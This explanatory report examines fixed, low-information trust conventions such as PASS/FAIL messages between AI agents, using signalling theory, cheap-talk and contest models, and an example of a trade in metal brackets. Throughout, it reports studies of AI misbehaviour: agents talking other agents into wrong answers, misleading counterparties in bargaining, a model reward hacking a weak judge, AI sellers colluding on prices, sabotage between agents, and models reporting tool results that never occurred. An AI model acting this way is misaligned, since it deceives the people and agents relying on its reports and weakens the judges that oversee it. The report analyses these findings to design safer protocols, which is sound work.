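# Low-information trust conventions for messages between AI agents

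## What a low-information trust convention is

A trust convention is a written rule, known to both sender and receiver, that defines what a message means and what the receiver does in response. The message is low-information when the sender must choose it from a small fixed set, such as PASS and FAIL, and cannot add an argument. The senders and receivers here are AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that pursue a task over many steps.

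AI agents that work for different people increasingly deal with each other in business. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators that make binding deals with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million from the British public research agency ARIA, aims to let agents coordinate, negotiate and verify with one another on people's behalf. Each agent has to decide how much to believe the other. No established field studies low-information trust conventions under that name. The theory comes mostly from economics, philosophy and biology, where the senders are people or animals, and researchers have tested only parts of it on AI agents.

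### One claim, sent two ways

Suppose a factory has made a batch of metal brackets, and the contract requires a strength test before the customer pays. The supplier's agent has to tell the buyer's agent that the batch met its test. In free text, the message might run:

> Great news on the brackets! Our lab ran the full strength test, and the results are among the best we have seen this year, well above what your contract requires. We know your assembly line is waiting, so we suggest releasing payment today to keep the truck on schedule.

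Under a trust convention, the same agent sends the word PASS and the batch number. The two companies have agreed beforehand on a page of text that defines PASS to mean that the supplier tested a sample from that batch by the method in the contract, and every bracket in the sample held. The page also contains the acceptance rule, a test fixed in advance that a receiver uses to accept or reject a message. Here, the buyer's agent releases payment if it receives PASS and holds payment if it receives FAIL or any other message.

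Only one sentence of the pitch is relevant to whether the brackets are strong enough, and it is vague about what the "full" test covers. Two buyers' agents could read it and reach different decisions. PASS leaves them much less to disagree about. It is pass/fail legible, meaning that any party, including an arbitrator a year later, can use the written rule to judge whether the message is acceptable and will get the same result.

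But neither version gives the buyer's agent any evidence. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a protocol for attaching evidence to messages between agents, starts from nearly the same situation, in which one agent reports that "the tests passed" and the receiver has only the sender's word for it. The message and the rule determine whether the claim is legible, but whether it is true depends on the brackets.

The buyer could test the brackets itself by breaking a few in its own lab. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) defines trust by such choices. An agent trusts a partner to the extent that it declines to pay for a check on the partner's answer, at the risk of a fatal mistake. A trust convention sets in advance when the receiver will skip the check.

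### Convention, signal and cheap talk

The standard philosophical account, from David Lewis (1969), defines a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, a situation in which people can match their actions in several ways and all gain by matching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together and don't care which of two restaurants they go to. In a Lewis convention, everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, has roughly the same preferences about the outcomes, and prefers general conformity as long as nearly everyone else conforms. Some other regularity would also have worked, such as driving on the left instead of the right. All this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

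The code in the bracket example fits Lewis's account well. The companies could have written 1 and 0, or GREEN and RED, but once both programs use PASS, neither side gains by switching alone. Honesty, however, fits the account badly. Lewis also described games in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, arbitrary signals can become reliable in such games as long as the two sides' interests align. When the batch is sound, supplier and buyer both want the payment to go through. When it is weak, the buyer wants to hold the money but the supplier still wants to be paid, so they lack the shared preferences Lewis required in exactly the case for which the buyer wanted a signal.

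Some of Lewis's critics, including Robert Sugden, argue that conventions need not solve coordination problems, and others stress that people punish those who break conventions. A trust convention is a convention in this looser sense. It needs both a shared code and a way to deal with the temptation to misuse that code.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper defined a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has also evolved. AI agents did not evolve in that way, but the Open Encyclopedia allows for a revised definition that includes learned or deliberate signals. A signal differs from a cue in that it has the function of benefiting its sender. A deer's limp, for example, is a cue to a wolf. PASS is a signal, but if the supplier's agent always took longer to answer after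 a failed test, that delay would be a cue.

An honest signal is one that matches the sender's actual state often enough for receivers to gain by heeding it. "Often enough" can be made exact. Let *q* be the share of PASS messages that are true, *b* the buyer's gain from paying for a sound batch, and *l* the loss from paying for a weak one. A buyer that would otherwise refuse every batch gains on average by heeding PASS when *qb* > (1 − *q*)*l*, or

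*q* > *l* / (*b* + *l*).

A fair number of false PASSes will do little harm if a weak bracket merely has to be replaced, but *q* has to be very close to 1 if the bracket holds up a hospital ceiling. According to an Oxford University Press chapter summary on animal signals, receivers tolerate some deception on the same condition, that they still gain on average by paying attention.

Mimicry is the use of a signal by a sender that lacks the property the signal stands for. For example, the harmless scarlet kingsnake has stripes like those of the venomous coral snake. A PASS for an untested batch is also mimicry. Language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, as Ghosh points out, so an honest company's agent can send a false PASS without anyone intending to deceive.

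Economists use the term cheap talk for "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication" (Farrell 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). Such talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that it is sometimes credible, though it does not generally lead to efficient outcomes. But suppose, in the bracket example, that nobody can check the batch and the buyer's agent pays on PASS. A supplier with a weak batch then gains by sending PASS, so PASS arrives with every batch and the buyer might as well ignore it. Limiting the vocabulary to two words does not remove that incentive. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT, lists this case, in which the sender wants the same action from the receiver whatever the facts, among those where no equilibrium is informative. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which no party gains by departing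 alone.)

A message is no longer cheap talk if lies can be detected and punished. In the two-agent game in *Verification Required* (2026), the receiver can pay to check some of the sender's claims but not others, and the sender is punished if caught lying about a checkable fact. Auditing some messages after they are sent, to check whether they were true, would likewise stop PASS from being cheap talk, provided that the supplier is penalized for a failed audit.

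### What keeps a signal honest

Some signals are reliable because they are hard to produce, and harder still for a sender without the quality they signal. Biologists call these handicap signals. *Notes on signaling theory*, a 2005 draft from the MIT Media Lab, gives the example of an elk's antlers, which signal strength because a large pair is too great a burden for a weak elk. The closest equivalent in the bracket trade is probably a long free-replacement warranty, which costs a firm little if its brackets hold and a great deal if they snap.

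Other signals are physically impossible to fake. A tiger scratches a tree as high as it can reach, so a high scratch means a big tiger. Biologists call such a signal an index. It may take the honest sender almost no effort, so Cronk (2005), in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, warns against treating every honest signal as a costly one. The distinction is not sharp, and the Open Encyclopedia classes the tiger example as costly signalling. Maynard Smith and Harper noted that the scratches would stop being reliable if small tigers learned to stand on boxes.

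An AI agent can fake any signal made of text, since a program can output any string of characters. The closest thing agents have to an index, a signal that can't be faked, is a record that the sender could not have written. In Ghosh's protocol, a separate service logs what each agent does, and a claim counts as proven only if it rests on records from some party other than the agent. Faking a claim is then as hard as corrupting the logging service.

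Conventional signals have neither protection. Their form is arbitrary, they are cheap to produce, and their meaning rests on shared usage. Certain sparrows show their rank by black markings on the chest, and drivers make way for a siren. PASS belongs here. According to the Oxford University Press summary, signals of this kind can evolve without any cost where sender and receiver rank the outcomes alike, and need a socially imposed cost where they do not. (The summary also lists threat signals that work by bringing the sender within a rival's reach. These have no obvious counterpart among programs.)

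According to the Media Lab's notes, the requirements for a socially imposed penalty depend on when the lie is discovered. A receiver that catches it at once can punish the sender on the spot. One that finds out later has to recognise the sender again, and a penalty to reputation requires telling others who the sender was. So a conventional signal between parties at a distance usually needs a credential, meaning data attached to a message that tie it to a particular sender or grant of authority and are hard to forge.

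According to the Media Lab's 2005 draft, "Online, nearly all signals are conventional signals." The remark was about people, but it seems at least as true of AI agents, since an agent can output PASS just as easily whatever the state of the brackets. Cronk distinguishes the cost of getting a message across from the cost that guarantees its honesty. A one-word message reduces the first cost without adding to the second.

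### Three meanings of "low-information"

People can mean at least three things when they call an exchange between agents low-information.

- **Few possible messages.** A sender that must choose among *N* messages conveys at most log₂ *N* bits with each. With PASS and FAIL that is one bit. This is the limit that keeps out the compliments and the waiting truck.
- **Few bits in the receiver's decision.** The buyer's agent pays or holds, which is one bit, whether it has read one word or a forty-page lab report. The free-text pitch also ends in a one-bit decision. Conversely, a single PASS can feed a complicated decision if the buyer's agent goes on to use it in setting the price of the next order.
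- **Few bits in the proof of who is speaking.** If the supplier's agent identifies itself by a secret code of *k* random bits, an impostor guesses the code on one try with probability 2⁻ᵏ. For eight bits that is one chance in 256, which is far too good for the impostor.

Using little information is an advantage in the first two senses and a weakness in the third. A digital signature of the type that Ghosh uses, Ed25519, takes 512 bits, several hundred times as many as the PASS it authenticates. The whole message, with one claim, has a median size of 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, or roughly 34,000 to 49,000 bits, because it also carries evidence for the claim. The evidence serves a different purpose from the signature, which shows who sent the message but doesn't prevent an agent from signing a lie with its own key.

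A reason to use a small vocabulary is therefore not a reason to use a short credential, and limiting a receiver to a one-bit decision does not protect it if it reads ten pages of persuasion first. The rest of this report depends on distinguishing the three senses.

### The evil bit

*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), an April Fools' joke, is the best-known example of a fixed signal with nothing to back it up. It proposes that senders of malicious internet packets mark them as malicious. A packet is a small unit of data with a header that contains its destination and other information, and one bit of the header was unused. Attack programs must set this bit to 1, and senders set it to 0 on packets with no evil intent. Firewalls, which filter incoming traffic, must drop every inbound packet marked 1 and must not drop packets marked 0.

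The convention is clear. It has two messages, a one-bit decision, and a written acceptance rule, so any two firewalls following it would treat the same packet the same way. It was also easy to implement. A post in the archive of the network operators' group NANOG (2003) shows that a developer of the FreeBSD operating system added support for it at 12:21 a.m. Pacific time on the day it was published.

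The evil bit protects nobody, because an attacker can easily set it to 0 and has every reason to. Bellovin writes, deadpan, in the section on security that security mechanisms "depend critically on the evil bit being set properly". A rule that suppliers must send FAIL for weak batches of brackets would have the same flaw if no audit, penalty or credential supported it.

Working agent protocols contain something similar. The Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol let agents publish the tools or skills they offer to other agents. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that such a listing amounts to one unverified bit. The caller can see that an agent lists a skill but not how often it gets the task right, so a reliable agent and an overclaimer look the same. Mittal reasons from economic theory and reports no new measurements. To supplement the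 listing, Mittal proposes adding test tasks whose answers the caller already knows, signed third-party evaluations, and a record of past results, so that an agent loses more by overclaiming than it gains.

One question about fixed conventions between agents is whether they can make messages checkable. An auditor can check a PASS against a written definition, but has no such standard for a phrase like "among the best we have seen this year". Someone must still be able to do the check with reasonable effort, and a false PASS must have consequences.

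The other question is whether they stop contests of persuasion. Such contests already cost buyers money. In retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. A stronger agent can't use free text to persuade a buyer's agent that acts only on PASS or FAIL. But the companies still have to agree on which test the rule names and which batches it covers, and if their agents negotiate those points in free text, the more persuasive agent may win there instead.

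## What happens when AI agents argue freely

Suppose the two companies in the bracket example have no written rule, and their agents settle everything in free text. The supplier's agent benefits from being more convincing and the buyer's agent from being harder to fool, so each side has a reason to answer the other's improvements with its own. Biologists described this kind of escalation in animals decades ago, and economists have a simple model of what it costs. Experiments clearly show that one AI agent can talk another into a mistake, but they provide much less evidence about whether the pressure to improve grows over time.

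### Loud signals and quiet ones

In 1984 the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins predicted that animal signals would evolve in two directions. Where sender and receiver have conflicting interests, senders evolve to manipulate and receivers to be sceptical, and the signals take more and more effort to produce. Where both gain if the message gets through, the signal shrinks to the form that takes the least effort to produce and that the receiver can still detect. They called these smaller signals "conspiratorial whispers". PASS is about as close to a whisper as a written message can get, while the free-text pitch, with its compliments and waiting truck, is closer to advertising.

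Few people had modelled this prediction when Jason Noble tested it, using game theory and simulated evolution, in *Co-operative and competitive signalling*. In Noble's basic game, chance sets a hidden state to high or low with equal probability. A high state might mean that the sender has found food. The sender sees the state and can send a signal at a cost *C*ₛ. The receiver knows only whether a signal came, and can respond at a cost *C*ᵣ. If it responds and the state is high, the sender gets *P*ₛ and the receiver gets *P*ᵣ. Either payoff can be negative, and the two have a conflict of interest when one payoff is positive and the other negative. With positive costs, honest signalling is stable only if

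*P*ₛ > *C*ₛ and *P*ᵣ > *C*ᵣ,

so both sides have to come out ahead after paying their costs.

Noble then let populations of 100 simulated animals evolve for 500 generations under 121 combinations of payoffs, with 25 runs of each. No stable communication appeared where interests conflicted, even when Noble allowed signals of any cost. This neither confirms nor refutes Krebs and Dawkins, because the receivers had stopped listening and there were no signals under conflict whose loudness Noble could measure. Loud signals did evolve in a narrower range of cases, where the sender gained a lot from a response and the receiver gained only slightly. Noble suggests that, by this logic, chicks should beg more loudly from their fathers than from their mothers in species where the father may not be the biological parent.

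Two variants of the simulation came closer to the predicted arms race. In one, receivers had an unrelated reason to respond easily, as if they used the same sense to detect food. In the other, receivers' strategies mutated at a tenth of the rate of senders' strategies. In both variants, senders got receivers to respond against the receivers' own interests, and the most costly signals appeared in just those cases.

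Both conditions may fit AI agents well. Developers train models to be helpful and to follow instructions, which could make them easy to sway for reasons unrelated to trade. A company may also leave its buying agent unchanged for months while suppliers keep improving the agents that write to it. But this is an analogy, and Noble's simulations contained no language.

In another variant, the sender wanted a response whatever the hidden state was, like the supplier with a weak batch. Communication broke down almost completely, but it recovered when Noble made signals cost five times as much in the low state as in the high one. Free text like PASS costs the same in either state.

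### What a contest costs

Noble's receivers could ignore every signal, but a buyer that needs brackets has to choose a supplier, so the suppliers still have an order to compete for.

Economists often describe such competition with a contest model associated with Gordon Tullock. Two agents compete for a prize worth *V*, such as the profit on an order, and spend *x*₁ and *x*₂ on persuasion. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. The first agent's expected profit is therefore

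*V* × *x*₁ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁.

It gains by spending more until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

*V* × *x*₂ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 1.

The second agent faces the same condition with the subscripts swapped, so in equilibrium both spend the same amount *x*. The condition then reduces to *V* / 4*x* = 1, or *x* = *V*/4. Together they spend half the prize's value, and each wins half the time, as it would have if both had spent the same smaller amount.

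More competitors make this worse, because together they spend a larger share of the prize. With *n* contestants, each spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², for a total of (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. If ten suppliers compete for an order that would bring $10,000 in profit, each spends $900 on persuasion. Together they spend $9,000, or 90% of that profit.

Agents in the model choose once and simultaneously, but it can still illustrate escalation if two agents take turns responding to each other. An agent's most profitable reply to a rival that spends *x* is √(*Vx*) − *x*. If one agent opens by spending 1% of the prize, the best reply is 9%, the best reply to that is 21%, and the next is just under 25%. Spending levels off at 25% because neither agent gains by going higher.

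Cheaper text does not lower that ceiling. If the cost of generating a persuasive page falls to a tenth, each agent still spends *V*/4 but produces ten times as many pages. The model does not include the cost of reading them.

The result also holds only if the contestants value the prize equally, care only about average profit, cannot recover what they spent if they lose, and don't collude. AI sellers did collude in a pricing experiment reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Finally, the result requires both agents' spending to be equally effective. If each dollar spent by the first agent instead persuades as well as *k* dollars spent by the second, both spend *kV*/(1 + *k*)². When *k* = 3, each spends 3*V*/16, so the uneven contest wastes less money than the even one. But the more persuasive agent wins three times in four, regardless of which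 supplier makes the better brackets.

The assumption most open to dispute is that persuasion produces nothing of value. If a supplier pays for a better strength test and reports the result, the buyer learns something, so only part of the spending is wasted. The harm done by a contest of arguments therefore depends on whether the arguments inform the receiver or merely sway it.

### How easily one agent sways another

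In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether small talk before an argument changes how an AI model responds to it. A receiver that judged the argument purely on its content would reach the same verdict either way. The researchers paired two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3) and recorded how one copy answered a question on its own. The other copy then sent a single message arguing for a different answer. The questions were 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons between political figures. For each question and model, the researchers generated the argument once and reused it word for word in every condition.

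The argument alone changed between 36% and 78% of answers to the contentious questions, depending on the model, and between 23% and 61% of answers to the political comparisons. The researchers then added one of three things before the argument: three turns of friendly conversation between the models, a prewritten friendly exchange, or standing instructions to the listener that described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration. All three raised the persuasion rate significantly, though Gemini's rate rose less on the contentious questions. Rapport that the persuader built without any instructions worked about as well as rapport built on empathy or humour.

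The friendly talk had nothing to do with the questions, so the extra persuasion can't have come from evidence. Buyl and colleagues also gave the models a psychological questionnaire about how much they trusted their partner. Across the ways of building trust, the scores had either little correlation with the models' behaviour or a strongly negative one. A company therefore learns little about its agent's weak points by asking the agent whether it trusts a supplier.

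A persuader can also do damage in a group. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), three agents answered multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. They read one another's answers, revised their own, and decided by majority vote after three rounds. One agent was an adversary, which was given a wrong answer and told to convince the other two. The adversary reduced the group's accuracy by 10% to almost 40%.

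Some of that loss comes from the voting itself, because the adversary controls one vote in three and both of the other agents usually have to be right to outvote it. The change in accuracy between the first and last rounds measures persuasion more cleanly, since the adversary has its vote throughout. For four of the five models tested, group accuracy fell by between 9 and 30 percentage points from the first round to the last. For GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, the change ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9. Extending the discussion to nine rounds did not help, because agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back. A warning about a possible adversary helped only some models.

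In one part of the experiment, the researchers let the adversary write several arguments at each step and send only the one that a separate model ranked as most convincing. On the questions about common misconceptions, groups of GPT-4o agents went from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of 5, and the loss for GPT-3.5 grew from 26 points to 32. More effort at persuasion did increase the adversary's influence, as the contest model assumes, but these results don't show that the two are proportional.

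These were models from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may resist better. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) reports that models which reason at length before answering hold to their initial beliefs more firmly, but also become much more persuasive when they share that reasoning with the other side.

Groups of agents can reach wrong answers even without an adversary. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, debate sometimes lowered accuracy over time, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents gave up correct answers to agree with their peers. Bertalanič and Fortuna found in *The Cost of Consensus* that unguided debate among copies of one model amplified errors and, on hard benchmarks, often did worse than a single model working alone.

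The most influential agents are not always the most accurate. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes three models that debated what was wrong with photographed plants. Grok was among the least accurate and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet Qwen cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when explaining why it changed its own verdict. In the contest model's terms, Grok's high *k* did not reflect better diagnoses.

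Anthropic tested whether models can work out which source to distrust. A listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, who each described part of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict honest reports.

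As the liar lied more often, the share of correct routing decisions fell to 62% for the Sonnet models, Anthropic's mid-sized line, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better. This is encouraging for cases where an agent can compare reports, but the buyer of brackets often has only one source. If only the supplier has tested the batch, the buyer has no second report to check for a contradiction.

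In all of these experiments the sender followed a fixed script or fixed instructions and never learned from its failures. Its influence could still build up over several rounds of one conversation, as it did with Amayuelas and colleagues' adversary. This shows that receivers are susceptible, but an arms race also requires senders and receivers to adapt to each other.

### What agents say when they bargain

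Bargaining gives both agents something to gain by misleading each other, so an experimenter doesn't have to assign one to lie. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a private maximum price, and the seller had a private minimum. In each of up to six rounds, both named a price and sent a free-text message at the same time. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. If they never reached a deal, both got nothing.

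The researchers varied what each agent knew. In two of the four conditions, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. They ran five models, each against itself, 80 times per condition, and had another model rate the transcripts for honesty and credulity, each from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 meant outright lies, and a 4 meant being fully helpful even against one's own interest.

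In these two conditions, agents with an information advantage averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 on honesty. They seldom lied outright, according to the main rater, but they regularly misled. One seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The agents on the other side averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 on credulity, a little above the neutral score of 2. A second rating model distinguished lying from misleading differently but ranked the conditions in almost the same order.

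The dishonesty didn't help. The agent that knew less took the larger share of the gains from trade with all five models, between 58% and 70% on average. Game theory usually predicts the reverse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this mainly to the prices the agents offered. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit made opening offers beyond it about two thirds of the time and still ended up ahead, while agents that knew the limit made more moderate opening offers and conceded more.

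To test how much the text mattered, the researchers reran GPT-5.2 with prices but no messages. The uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, while the uninformed seller's hardly changed. A trust convention that banned free text but let agents name any price would therefore leave much of these advantages in place.

An agent can also know its own limit and still agree to a deal that breaks it. In single-good bargaining in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer in 13 negotiations, even though it knew what the good was worth to it or what it cost. None of the 13 occurred when the agents had full information. A safeguard outside the conversation blocked all 13 trades. It was in effect an acceptance rule that the other agent's arguments could not influence.

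### Signs of escalation

The best evidence of change over time comes from training, in which a model repeats a task many times and developers reinforce whatever earned a reward. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own bargaining profit. The reward did not explicitly cover deception. The trained agents got better prices, but their honesty scores fell by 0.35 when they trained as buyers and by up to 0.72 when they trained as sellers. In one configuration, the average price rose above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

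The trained buyers gained through their messages, and their price advantage almost disappeared when the text channel was off. The trained sellers relied more on aggressive offers. They kept their price advantage without messages, but in one condition the share of negotiations that ended in a deal dropped from 63% to 2.5%.

When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the pair closed fewer deals and wasted up to 14% of the possible gains from trade. The contest model also produces waste, but through spending on persuasion rather than lost deals. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers became less honest and buyers became slightly more credulous, whereas Krebs and Dawkins would have expected the buyers, as receivers, to become more sceptical. The experiment covers only one small model, and the agents kept no memory between games, so buyers could not learn who had cheated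 them.

A second case comes from research on debate, a method of supervising AI in which two models argue and a judge decides who is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker model that served as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

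The researchers then added a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. This is the closest match to Krebs and Dawkins's ever louder signals in the AI agent research described here. It also matches Noble's variant in which receivers adapt more slowly than senders, since the judge's training had stopped and it could not adapt. Limiting each critique to 150 words kept the contest balanced.

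Negotiations between copies of the same model in *Who Should Know What?* also showed smaller signs of escalation. When the agents had full information, 17 of 30 negotiations included a final offer, and demands increased in 13 of those 17. With coarser information, 5 of 30 included a final offer, and demands increased in 2 of those 5. These numbers are small, and the increases occurred within single conversations. Agents with conflicting tasks in one of Anthropic's experiments escalated much further, but through sabotage rather than argument.

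There is some evidence of growing resistance to persuasion, but it concerns people rather than AI agents. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade people to choose right or wrong answers on a quiz that paid for correct ones. It was more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to persuade, but its influence waned over repeated interactions and theirs did not. No experiment described here follows two populations of AI agents that keep adapting to each other in a real market, where a full arms race would have to appear.

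### What free argument is good for

Kenton and colleagues' main result favours argument. Once the word limit was in place, training with a critic kept the judge's verdicts about as reliable as before for much longer than training without one, and the solver kept its peak accuracy instead of losing it. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, another round of debate compensated.

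Reading arguments on both sides can also help people judge more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had non-experts judge debates about scientific and technological developments between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. After reading a debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI expert argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

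A supplier's pitch is more like the single expert's argument than the debate. Nobody has the job of arguing that the brackets are weak unless the buyer brings in a critic or a rival supplier has access to the same test results. Success in debate experiments is therefore little reason to believe one interested party.

The results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let small panels of judges discuss their verdicts. On panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed on more diverse panels.

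*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for some of these differences. On code and logic problems that a program could check, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the two pairings of models where debate made no difference, the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Checking can require spending resources, as it does in MixTalk, the game from *Verification Required*.

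In that study, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This favours short arguments over none. However, Kenton and colleagues point out that the 150-word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly enough for the judge to follow.

The strongest case for letting agents say what they like comes from Anthropic's "hidden profile" experiment. Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, then voted. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have led the group to the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models succeeded in only 17% to 36%, which is below the 50% expected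 by chance.

To succeed, an agent has to recognise that its private fact matters, say so, and persuade three others who have good reason to disagree. Scepticism makes that harder, so Anthropic argues that no single level of trust can fix both this failure and the one in the scout experiment. An agent that trusts everyone will follow the lying scout, while an agent that sticks with the majority will ignore the one colleague who knows better.

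Most of these groups failed despite having free discussion, so the experiment does not show that free discussion solves the problem. It does show what a fixed vocabulary could lose. Suppose the supplier's agent knows that the brackets passed the contract's strength test but that the steel becomes brittle below freezing, and the buyer plans to use them outdoors in Norway. Under the written rule, PASS is true and the buyer's agent pays. The brittleness should have stopped the sale, but neither PASS nor FAIL can express it.

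## How many different messages can stay credible

The convention could address the brittle steel by allowing more messages. It could add a third word for batches that are strong but brittle, or replace PASS with a strength score from 0 to 100. But the buyer gains from the extra messages only if it has reason to believe them. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how many different messages can be credible when lying carries no penalty and the two sides want slightly different things.

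### A small disagreement

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects both. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture derives, step by step, the version that economists apply most often. In it, the sender knows a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants its action *y* to equal *t*. The sender wants *y* to equal *t* + *b*, where the bias *b* is a positive number that both sides know. Each side loses the square of the distance between *y* and its ideal, so the receiver loses (*y* − *t*)² and the sender loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)².

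In the bracket trade, *t* could be the true strength of a batch and *y* the load rating that the buyer gives it. The supplier wants a somewhat higher rating than the buyer does, because highly rated brackets sell for more, but not a far higher one, because brackets that snap come back under warranty. Both therefore want stronger brackets to get higher ratings, so their interests overlap more than those of a buyer and a supplier that wants payment for every batch, sound or weak.

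Suppose the supplier's agent reports the exact strength and the buyer's agent believes it. If *b* is 0.1 and the true strength is 0.5, the supplier's agent does best to report 0.6, since the buyer will then choose the supplier's ideal rating. A buyer that knows the bias will subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the supplier gains by reporting 0.7, and so on. Exact reports can't stay credible because a supplier can always imitate one with a slightly stronger batch.

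Ranges can survive because the next message up is a big jump. Let LOW mean a strength below some cut *c*, and HIGH a strength above it. The buyer's best rating after LOW is the middle of the lower range, *c*/2, and after HIGH it is (1 + *c*)/2. A supplier whose batch lies exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two words, or else suppliers just to one side of it would gain by sending the wrong one. Its ideal rating, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the buyer's two ratings:

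*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the buyer's ratings are 0.15 and 0.65. A supplier with a batch of strength 0.25 would like a rating of 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the supplier truthfully sends LOW.

The buyer's mean squared error, the average of (*y* − *t*)², is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no message, the buyer would rate every batch 0.5 and the error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. A rational buyer's ratings are right on average whatever the supplier writes, so the supplier's average loss is always the buyer's error plus *b*². Since *b*² is fixed, the supplier gains as much as the buyer.

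### From two ranges to several

The same condition has to hold at every cut when there are more than two ranges. If two neighbouring ranges had equal lengths, their middles would average to the cut between them. They need to average to the cut plus *b*, so the middle of the upper range has to move up by 2*b*, which requires its far end to move up by 4*b*. Each range is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the first has length *ℓ*, the lengths add up to *Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this total has to equal 1. Since *ℓ* must be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if

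2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

A message can credibly distinguish two ranges only if *b* is below 1/4, and three only if *b* is below 1/12. So when *b* is at least 1/12 but below 1/4, a message can credibly distinguish at most two ranges. When *b* is 1/4 or more, no message is credible.

| Bias *b* | Most ranges possible | Cuts | Receiver's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |
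| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |

Crawford and Sobel proved under more general assumptions that a sender in equilibrium effectively reports only the range in which its observation lies. Their theorem that such equilibria exist is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in its proof and supplied a correct one in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

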